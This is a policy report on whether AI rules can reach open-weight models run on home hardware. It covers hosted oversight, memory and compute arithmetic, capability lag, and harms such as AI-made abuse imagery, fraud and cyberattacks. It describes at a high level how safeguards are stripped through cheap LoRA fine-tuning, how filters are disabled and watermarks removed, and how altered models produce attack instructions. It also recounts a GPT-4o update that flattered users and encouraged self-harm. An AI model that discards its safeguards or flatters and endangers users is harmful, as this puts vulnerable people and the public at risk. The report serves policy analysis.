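# Whether AI rules can reach privately owned consumer hardware

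## How running a model at home removes the usual points of oversight

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) do so through a website or app that sends their requests to a company's data centre and returns the answers. Since about 2023, people have also been able to download an AI model and run it on consumer hardware, meaning machines that private people buy and keep at home, such as gaming graphics cards, laptops and small desktop computers built for AI. The request then stays on the user's machine, so no company sees it and no regulator can ask a company about it. Governments have begun to regulate AI, but mostly by placing duties on companies, and it is unclear how much of that regulation could ever apply to a machine in someone's home.

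### Weights, and who holds them

The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes them as the settings a model learns in training that shape how it responds. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the model predicts that text well. For a leading model, this takes a data centre. Inference, the use of the finished weights to produce an answer, takes far less hardware. A computer loads the file into memory and performs a set series of calculations for each piece of text it produces. Local inference is inference on a machine the user controls.

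Two techniques matter for home use. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits in less memory but loses some quality. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

A hosted model runs on the servers of a company that keeps the weights, and users reach it through an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy, run and alter the weights. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the training process. This hardly matters for oversight, because a person needs only the weights to run the model.

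Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have published it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

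Oversight disappears when users run open-weight models on their own machines. Open weights alone do not remove it. Cooley describes firms that run these models on their own servers for paying customers, and such firms can screen requests much as OpenAI does.

### A request to a hosted service

Suppose a user asks for help planning an attack on a public building. The large AI companies have published enough about their checks for a reader to trace what would happen to such a request.

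Oversight of a hosted model starts with an account, which the company can use to link a user's activity over time and can close. Sometimes the company also learns the user's name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks some users for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

Software then screens the request, usually with a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags forbidden content. When a biology question to Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, is flagged, the system passes it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, Anthropic set the boundary so wide that the classifier caught almost every biology query, including harmless ones. An update in August cut diversions to the less capable model by about 85 per cent.

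If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still answering historical and factual questions about it. Training puts this behaviour into the weights, so copying the weights copies the behaviour too.

The company then checks the answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of an image generator in which prompts that OpenAI wrote to defeat its own rules produced 685 forbidden images. The check on the prompt caught 77 per cent of them, the check on the finished image caught 87 per cent, and the two together caught 96 per cent and missed 27 images. Results from attack prompts are a poor guide to everyday traffic, but they show why companies use several checks, since each one misses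 some violations.

The exchange also goes into a log. For customers who build products on its models, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps consumer chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as violations. Logs matter because a person can spread a plan over several innocent-looking questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks what security tools can detect. The logs are not always complete, because OpenAI lets approved business customers keep their content out of them. OpenAI has also built an automated monitor that sends the company only a narrow warning signal. Anthropic requires 30 days of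 retention for business users of its most capable models.

When OpenAI's systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context. They can ban the user, close that person's other accounts and try to block new ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The total covers every kind of breach, including use from a country Anthropic does not serve, so it is not a count of dangerous people.

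OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, which could well include a plan to attack a building. OpenAI and Anthropic also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. According to OpenAI, the center reviews the reports and sends them on to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026; Anthropic made 15,079. Over the same six months, OpenAI counted 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 620 for other records.

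### The same request on a home computer

When the same person types the same request at home, any company that wrote the program running the model takes no part in the exchange. Ollama, which makes a widely used program of this kind, says it does not see users' prompts when they run models locally, though the same program can also send prompts to cloud-hosted models, which process them on Ollama's servers. A local user has no account to suspend, and there is no classifier unless the user installs one. Developers can publish filters alongside their weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

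A model run at home still refuses some requests. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a literature review, includes a small test of several models running on a laptop and others reached over the internet. The hosted models refused when asked about the violent overthrow of a government, and so did most of the local ones. The hosted models also refused to write false information about an election, except that the French service Mistral wrote some about an American election but not about a French one. The local models generally complied. The test used only a few prompts from May 2025, and Sokhansanj does not present it as a rigorous analysis, so it is weak evidence. It does suggest that an unmodified open-weight model has some refusals built in, but fewer than a hosted service.

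One local model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that someone had altered to remove its refusals, responded differently to the violent request and produced explicit instructions for attacks on buildings and for mass killing. Such alterations cost little. Sokhansanj cites researchers who spent under $200 to remove nearly all the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Another group needed 100 examples and one hour on a single consumer graphics card to make Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with nearly all the unsafe prompts it had refused. Most users do not need to alter a model themselves, because thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, according to Casper and colleagues.

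When a model runs at home, no second system inspects its answers. Hosted image services add hidden marks that identify a picture as AI-made, but Tse and colleagues note that a local user can run a model without them or strip them out. Any log is stored on the user's own disk, where the user can delete it. Because no reviewer reads the conversation, nobody can warn the police, who have to learn of a planned crime from something outside the chat, such as a purchase, a message or a witness.

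Oversight of hosted models is already incomplete. Filters miss things, some business customers leave no readable log, and a patient person can rephrase a question until it gets through. Running a model at home makes it easier to get a single harmful answer, but it makes a larger difference to oversight over time. A hosting company can read a user's fifth question in light of the first four, connect them to one account, and cut that account off, while no outsider can do any of this when the model runs at home.

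### Rules written for companies and data centres

Current AI law mostly binds developers, deployers (organisations that use a model in a product or service) and the data centres they depend on. Lawmakers often identify the most powerful models by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a marker for models that pose "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce the risks they find and report to the authorities. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Trump administration began to dismantle the order in January 2025.

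A graphics card that sustained a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁵ of them. The duty therefore falls on a company with a data centre, and it applies to training the model. Someone who downloads the trained model and asks it questions does no training, and fine-tuning it at home adds a negligible amount of computation.

The training-compute threshold can also miss models that people run at home, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a procedure known as distillation. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen on the output of its R1 model, which was too large for ordinary home machines in its original form. The small models became more capable without a training run of R1's size. Sokhansanj concludes that training compute can be an insufficient measure of risk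 for local models.

Sokhansanj argues that writers on AI policy tend to assume, without saying so, that AI runs in data centres, where a regulator can at least see that the computers exist. Engineers make a similar assumption when they rely on safeguards that work only if nobody fine-tunes the model and runs it elsewhere. Open weights and better home computers invalidate both assumptions. To learn whether a local model is analysing private data or making deepfakes, the authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

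The argument is strongest against rules about use, such as a duty to label AI-made pictures or a ban on some application, because these have little effect where nobody can observe the use. It is weaker against duties that apply before release, because requiring a developer to test a model before publishing it affects what every later user receives, even if nobody can observe how they use it. Sokhansanj also concedes that evidence about the misuse of local models is limited and that much of the concern extrapolates from hosted ones. The remedies in *Local AI Governance* are largely voluntary: community norms for labelling, safety software that users can configure or switch off, and protection from liability for those who take precautions. These might well help careful people, but it is hard to see how they would stop someone who intends harm.

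### What people gain from local use

A large part of the appeal of local models is also that no provider can see how they are used. Sokhansanj begins with privacy and professional confidentiality. Medical researchers have used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports and have built an offline chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure. Lawyers worry that if a provider logs their prompts, a security breach could expose what a client told them, or a court could decide that the material has lost its legal privilege. Political activists may want to draft material where neither a company nor a state can read it.

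Another reason to run a model at home is independence from providers. A company can raise its prices, change its terms or withdraw a model, sometimes not by choice. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and required the company to prevent foreign nationals from accessing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July, whereas a model on a home computer would have kept working.

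Local users can also adapt a model to a language or trade that large developers neglect, and they avoid filters that catch legitimate questions, as Fable 5's biology classifier did. Some of these benefits don't require a home machine. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own servers, with its own logs and access rules. But an individual who wants no company to read the conversation has few alternatives to running a model locally, and any rule that restored outside monitoring would remove that privacy along with the risk.

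### Four places where a rule could attach

When no company hosts the model, lawmakers need another point of control, meaning a person, company or object that a rule can apply to. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access to open-weight models would, by itself, push the problem into less visible places. It recommends several layers of control, from norms for releasing models to checks in hardware. A home computer has four possible points of control.

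The earliest point of oversight is the release of a model's weights. A rule can bind the developer who publishes them or the website that distributes them, because each is still an identifiable organisation. Oversight becomes harder once people have copied the weights. Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, took down a model that its maker had fine-tuned on hateful posts from the forum 4chan, but people could still download it elsewhere.

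A government could regulate chip sales because chips are physical objects sold through shops. It could restrict who buys powerful graphics cards or keep a register of owners, though people also use the same cards to play video games.

A rule could instead apply to the device through a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function in the chip or its built-in software that reports on or limits how the chip is used. One form is attestation, in which the chip issues a signed statement about its identity or the software it is running. The mechanism would have to keep working in a machine whose owner may want to disable it.

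The user is then the only one left to regulate. The law can punish harmful acts done with a model, and it could also make it an offence to possess certain weights or to disable a control in the device. None of this needs a company's cooperation, but to enforce a ban on possession the police would have to find out what is stored on a private computer.

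## What a home computer can and cannot do with AI

Running a finished AI model mostly requires memory, and a good gaming computer has enough for some capable models. Training a large model from scratch requires so much computation that it would take a home computer thousands of years, but adapting a finished model can take less than a day.

### How much memory a model needs

To run a model quickly, a graphics card holds all the weights in its own memory, along with some temporary data. A short formula gives the total:

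*memory in bytes = (number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) + working memory*

A model with 32 billion weights, also called parameters, needs 16 gigabytes to store them at 4 bits (half a byte) each, plus working memory. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so the model fits. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and one card can hold less than a tenth of that.

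Most of the working memory goes to a cache. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cache stores intermediate results for each token to avoid computing them again, so it grows as a conversation gets longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allows about 7 gigabytes for a cache of 8,000 tokens and another 2 for the software. On those assumptions, a 24-gigabyte card such as the older RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 27 billion weights, and the RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. Some models reason at length before they answer and produce 20,000 tokens, which increases the cache to about 16 gigabytes. The 32-billion-weight model would then not fit on the RTX 5090 unless the software compressed the cache.

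Most of the reduction to this size comes from quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, the same 32-billion-weight model needs 64 gigabytes. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest available level. The scale factors also take up some space, so Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per weight instead of 0.5. Quality falls quickly at much below 4 bits per weight.

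| Number of weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Multiple of a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | 0.4 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 |
| 35 billion | 6 | 26.3 GB | 0.8 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 64 GB | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 16 |
| 2.4 trillion | 4 | 1,200 GB | 38 |

The last row shows the size of the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes that model and a smaller one in the same family, which has 27 billion weights and fits on one card.

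### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Much of such a model is divided into blocks of weights called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but activates only 3 billion at a time, according to Alibaba Cloud. The computer still has to store all 35 billion, because the next token may need different experts. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB* (2026) estimates that the weights take up 26.3 gigabytes at 6 bits each, which leaves less than 6 of the card's 32 gigabytes for everything else.

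The design saves time because the chip has to read every weight that a token uses from memory to produce that token. An RTX 5090 reads its own memory at roughly 1,800 gigabytes a second, while the ordinary memory in a desktop computer supplies perhaps 90. If a 16-gigabyte model uses all its weights for every token, it can produce at most about 110 tokens a second from the card's memory and fewer than 6 from ordinary memory. A model that activates 3 billion weights at 4 bits requires reading only 1.5 gigabytes per token, so it could in principle produce 60 tokens a second from ordinary memory. Real speeds are lower, but this roughly tenfold reduction in the data read per token is why people can now run models that are too big for their cards.

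Home computers can run AI models too large for their graphics memory by keeping some of the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk. *Alibaba’s latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a model with 57 billion weights, 20 billion of which form a lookup table that can sit on a solid-state drive. With the table stored there, the 4-bit version needs 21 to 25 gigabytes of graphics and ordinary memory combined, which many gaming computers have.

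Axel Labs, which makes software for running models, ran a DeepSeek model with 748 billion weights on a single RTX 4090 by relying mostly on a large amount of ordinary memory, according to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026). Even at 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 374 gigabytes. A determined hobbyist can build such a machine, but a normal gaming computer has far less memory. For example, the HP gaming desktop with an RTX 5090 that Windows Central describes comes with 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

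### What the hardware costs

In 2025, Epoch AI described the RTX 5090 as costing under $2,500. By September 2026 it cost at least twice that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Club386's *Regular Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 cards sail beyond $5,090* found the cheapest one in the United States at $5,169, against a list price of about $2,000, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* mentions prices of $9,000. Cheaper cards have also risen in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, reported in November that graphics cards had become 35 per cent more expensive in three months.

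Much of the pressure on prices comes from AI itself. Wccftech (2026) blames the AI boom for a worldwide shortage of memory chips, and Khullar (2026), in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump*, also cites higher charges from TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Prices are uneven enough that Windows Central found the HP desktop on sale for $4,390, $410 less than the cheapest RTX 5090 on its own at the retailer Newegg.

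Cards with more memory cost much more. Wccftech puts the price of a 96-gigabyte Nvidia workstation card at $13,250. Six of them would hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight and cost about $80,000, not counting the rest of the computer. A small company or a rich enthusiast could pay that, but few households would.

Older, cheaper cards remain useful. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports about 200 tokens a second from two RTX 3090s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The model tested, from the American company Thinking Machines, has 26 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them per token.

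### How far home models trail the best ones

Epoch AI's 2025 study measured how long it takes for a model that fits on one gaming card to match the best model anywhere. The researchers set a size limit for each generation of card, 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090's and 40 billion for the RTX 5090's, and picked the strongest open-weight models under each limit. They then fitted one straight line to those models' scores over time and another to the leading models' scores, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

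The lag varied by test. It was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. It was 6.3 months on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months but warned that it may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

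A rough comparison using later data from Epoch AI suggests that in early 2026, models that fit on one graphics card were closer to a year than six months behind the leading model. The data come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights scored 144 in February 2026, a level that the leading model had passed 11 months earlier. Its successor, Qwen 3.6, was 12 months behind in April, and Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, was 15 months behind. The index differs from the measure used in the 2025 study, so these figures do not establish that the gap has widened.

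A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, followed in August. It is small enough at 4 bits for a 24-gigabyte card, and NVIDIA presents it as a coding assistant for a single graphics card. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and came within one point of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. Luna scores 156 on Epoch AI's scale, a score the leading model had reached in February. If Qwen3.8-27B matched Luna in general, it would be about six months behind the leading models.

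Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of its index, which includes long software and office tasks, and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on it. New tests change every model's score, so the drop from 52 on the previous version is not very informative by itself. The model still does very well compared with similar models, whose median score is 11, but it is slow, taking almost 29 minutes per task compared with a median of under 16.

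Alibaba has continued to release models of this size. Hermes (2026), in *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card*, reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B came out on 4 December under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. It, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and the 57-billion-weight Qwen 4 model are among the strongest models that a single gaming card can now run, in some cases using ordinary memory as well.

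The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but they do not fit on a graphics card. Epoch AI measured their lag for each day from January to late May 2026 by finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. "Clearly better" allows for statistical uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

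Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. Ihle (2026) measured the first effect across 17 benchmarks by timing how long open-weight models took to reach a score after a closed model first reached it. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as very far behind on a few unfamiliar kinds of test, though it rejects the idea that the Chinese models are merely good at benchmarks.

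Inkling 2 Mini, a model that can run on a home computer, beat Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, Botmonster Tech reports, but ranked below it in the first independent test of real coding work. In that test, Inkling 2 Mini read the code but did not edit any files. One test is weak evidence about a model, but benchmark scores can hide this kind of failure.

If the largest open-weight models are 8 to 10 months behind on unseen questions, a model that fits on one graphics card is probably more than a year behind on them. A gaming computer may well be able to do in a year or two what only a hosted model can do today, which gives regulators time to study a capability before it reaches people's homes. But this delay is an average over general tests, and a developer who concentrated on one skill could make it considerably shorter for that skill.

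Companies can also generate more text than home users can. Qwen3.8-27B produced 128 million tokens during Artificial Analysis' tests, at a measured speed of 64 tokens a second on hosted services. A computer handling one request at a time at that speed would need 23 days to produce as many. A gaming card can shorten this by handling several requests at once, but a data centre can run thousands of copies of the model.

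### What it takes to train a model

To train a model, a computer performs about six operations per weight for each token of training text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. The total is therefore about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens.

Assume that a gaming card sustains 8 × 10¹³ useful operations a second. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises about 40 times as many, but that figure counts very low-precision arithmetic under ideal conditions, and most training needs higher precision. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, would take

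10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹³) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years.

Even at the advertised rate, it would take more than 900 years. Training small models at home is impractical too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 5.5 × 10²³ operations to train gpt-oss-20b, which runs comfortably on one card. Training it on that card would have taken about 220 years.

Fine-tuning takes far less computation because it uses so little text. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on ten million tokens, roughly the length of 75 long books, takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the card completes in just under 7 hours.

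Memory is the harder constraint here. Ordinary fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight, and at a typical 16 bytes per weight, the 32-billion-weight model would need 512 gigabytes. Home users avoid this with LoRA, which lets them keep the original weights frozen and stored at 4 bits each, so the model takes up little more memory than when it runs.

### Pooling many machines

Forty thousand cards could in theory do in one year the work that would take one card 40,000 years. At $5,000 each they would cost $200 million, but people already own millions of gaming cards, so the more serious obstacle is communication. In a data centre, the chips exchange their adjustments to the weights after every small batch of text. For a 32-billion-weight model at 16 bits, each full set of adjustments is 64 gigabytes, which would take about seven hours to send over a home connection that uploads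 20 megabits a second. Pooled training reduces this traffic by having each machine train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed.

The method works on a modest scale. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on data-centre machines, not gaming computers, spread over three continents. The model scored 100 on Epoch AI's index, about level with a small Llama 2 model from July 2023. OpenAI's o1, which came out less than three weeks after INTELLECT-1, scored 143.

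Prime Intellect took an easier approach with INTELLECT-2 in May 2025, starting from a finished open-weight model with 32 billion weights. It used scattered machines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Most of the machines only had to generate attempts and send them back, so they exchanged much less data with one another. In March 2026 another project published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took around 4.8 × 10²³ operations, close to the figure for gpt-oss-20b and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. A copy of its weights at 16 bits fills 144 gigabytes, which again suggests that the participants had professional equipment.

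These figures will change as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need a sixth of the computation to reach the same result. If that continued for five years, a result that now takes one card 40,000 years would take it about five. The trend may not last that long, and some of the improvements may only work on large clusters. Still, the gains so far are considerable. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-20b scored 137 in August 2025, eight points above a Llama model from 13 months earlier that was about twenty times its size. For now, home users depend on the companies that train capable models and choose to publish the weights.

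## Which harms start on personal computers

People can misuse a model on a gaming card in many ways, but the home computer does not always make much difference. A swindler without a local model can open an account with a hosted one, and a terrorist with good instructions still has to build the weapon. Three questions help to pick out the harms that a rule on home computing could reduce:

1. Can someone do the harm with hardware that people keep at home?
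2. Does it depend on local use, or would a hosted service or a rented data-centre chip serve as well?
3. Is there a later step at which others can stop the harm more easily?

The case for a rule on home computers is strongest when home hardware is enough to cause the harm, the offender has no good substitute for it, and no one would have a later chance to intervene. Few harms meet all three conditions.

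Substitutes matter in judging marginal risk, which is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do by other means. These substitutes include every open-weight model already in circulation, which nobody can recall, and data-centre chips, which people can rent by the hour to run an open-weight model of their choice. The rental company has an account and a payment record for the customer, but it does not normally read the model's output.

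Police and charities have recorded some harms in large numbers, while for others the only evidence is laboratory tests or forecasts. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they did not take this as evidence of safety.

### Sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent

Sexual imagery is the best-documented harm. *Harm without limits* (2026) is a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. It reports that the charity's analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. Britain sorts such material into three grades of severity, and 65 per cent of the AI videos fell into the worst grade, compared with 43 per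 cent of the other criminal videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 AI images for the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025.

AI material is still a small part of the problem. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of every kind in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The charity cautions on its annual data page, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, that the AI total depends partly on where its analysts look. The analysts probably miss some AI images, because they record an image as AI-made only when its source or embedded data indicates this.

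Surveys of victims suggest a much larger number. UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT found that within a year, people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). In South Korea in 2024, organised groups on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people at more than 200 schools and universities and in the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92 per cent of the victims, and teenagers made up over 80 per cent of those arrested.

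According to the Internet Watch Foundation, offenders can adapt an image model to produce sexual abuse imagery of a particular child on an ordinary laptop, with a few dozen pictures and less than an hour of training. They use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power and produces a small file that is easy to share. In December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum. Some reproduced the faces of known victims.

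It is less clear how much offenders depend on local use. The charity calls open models that run offline "the tool of choice" for making this material. Some of the forums its analysts monitor ban members who use hosted tools, warning that these tools might keep data and identify them.

Police cases show more use of hosted tools. A man in Topeka, Kansas, uploaded photographs of people he knew to a public AI platform, according to the US Department of Justice. He used pictures of about 32 women to create child abuse images and made pornographic fakes of 50 to 60 women. Investigators in Ohio found traces of more than two dozen AI platforms and over 100 online models on one man's devices, TechSpot reports. A man from Charlotte, North Carolina, had over 30,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse and used an AI platform to make such images, the Department of Justice found.

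Other offenders worked on their own machines. Newsday (2024) reported that a British man took orders for abuse images in online chat rooms, made them with the AI function of a desktop graphics program, and received an 18-year prison sentence. In Wisconsin, police seized a software engineer's laptop containing more than 13,000 AI images. Prosecutors said hundreds or thousands of them showed child abuse, according to The Star's *US software engineer uses AI and creates trove of 'realistic images'* (2024).

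Evidence from forums overstates local use because analysts watch forums where cautious offenders gather. Police cases understate it because the police mostly catch people who left a trace, and a hosted service leaves more traces than a local model. The true share of local use probably lies somewhere in between. Offenders can make such images without a local model, but having one lets them train it on a chosen victim and removes the risk that a company will notice.

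How much harm a new model adds is also disputed. In the Wisconsin case, a Justice Department official argued that better safeguards on future image tools would do little to stop skilled offenders from running the old ones at home, according to a passage quoted by GC Police News. This argument is probably right about still images but weaker for video, because the jump from 13 videos to 3,443 came in the year that open video models spread widely. The timing does not prove that the models caused the rise, but it suggests that a new release can add substantial harm even when older tools remain available.

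Sharing the images is a later step, and it can bring offenders to the attention of police. Instagram reported the Wisconsin engineer to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which alerted the police. In February 2025, authorities in 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an operation against a group distributing AI-made abuse images. Sharing also causes much of the damage to victims. In a 2017 Canadian survey of survivors, two-thirds named the endless circulation of their images as a central source of trauma.

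Services for victims also work at this stage. Report Remove lets British children report sexual images of themselves and have them blocked online. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes were made with ordinary photo editing.

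A person who makes abuse images at home and shows them to nobody may never come to the attention of the police, although making or keeping them is already a crime in many places. In the Topeka case, an IT professional noticed criminal activity on the man's computer. One offender can also have many victims. Croft (2026), in *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*, reported that a former school vendor in Georgia received 40 years in prison in September 2026 for turning pictures of more than 150 minors into abuse images. Of all the harms on record, making such images comes closest to meeting the three conditions.

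### Fraud and voice cloning

A home computer can write far more scam messages than one person could send by hand. At 64 tokens a second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Qwen3.8-27B, it produces about 5.5 million tokens a day, or some 18,000 messages of 300 tokens each. A home computer can also run voice cloning models, which imitate a particular person from a recording. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen abuse videos with what appear to be cloned voices. They also describe new models that turn a picture, a sound recording and a written description into a talking video.

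Most of the recorded misuse involves hosted models, partly because the companies that run them can see it. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, notes that leading AI companies have caught criminals and state-backed groups using their services for spam, disinformation and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). For propaganda, Sokhansanj cites a Russian-backed outlet that produced 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using GPT-3, a hosted OpenAI model. Small local models can do similar work. In one experiment, three such models from 2023 wrote false election stories, and more than half the time readers could not tell the stories from human writing.

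Swindlers have good substitutes for a model on a home computer, including hosted models and human labor. A local model spares them the risk of losing an account, which may matter to a gang that companies have already banned. But fraud makes money only if a message or call reaches a victim and the victim sends money. Email providers and telephone companies can intervene at the first point, and banks can delay unusual transfers at the second. They can do this whether the words came from a local model, a hosted one or a person.

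### Cyberattacks

In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models tested how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack a simulated company network (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). A complete attack takes 32 steps, ending with data theft. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work a month earlier, reached step 11, according to TechInformed. The leading American models, all hosted, averaged 28.5.

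The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. The Decoder reports that on a separate set of 41 tasks that required completely breaking into a piece of software, the leading American models succeeded 20 times and neither open-weight model succeeded once.

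The AI model Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, these take up 1,400 gigabytes, the combined memory of 44 top gaming cards. The paper also reports that the model's built-in safeguards did not block offensive cyber requests. An attacker would rent data-centre chips to run it, so limiting gaming cards would not affect this risk today.

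That may change soon. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the hacking ability of a hosted model from February and the overall ability of one from the previous December. This puts the largest open-weight models about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. If home models are as far behind in hacking as they are on general tests, a model that runs on a gaming computer could match Kimi K3's hacking ability during 2027.

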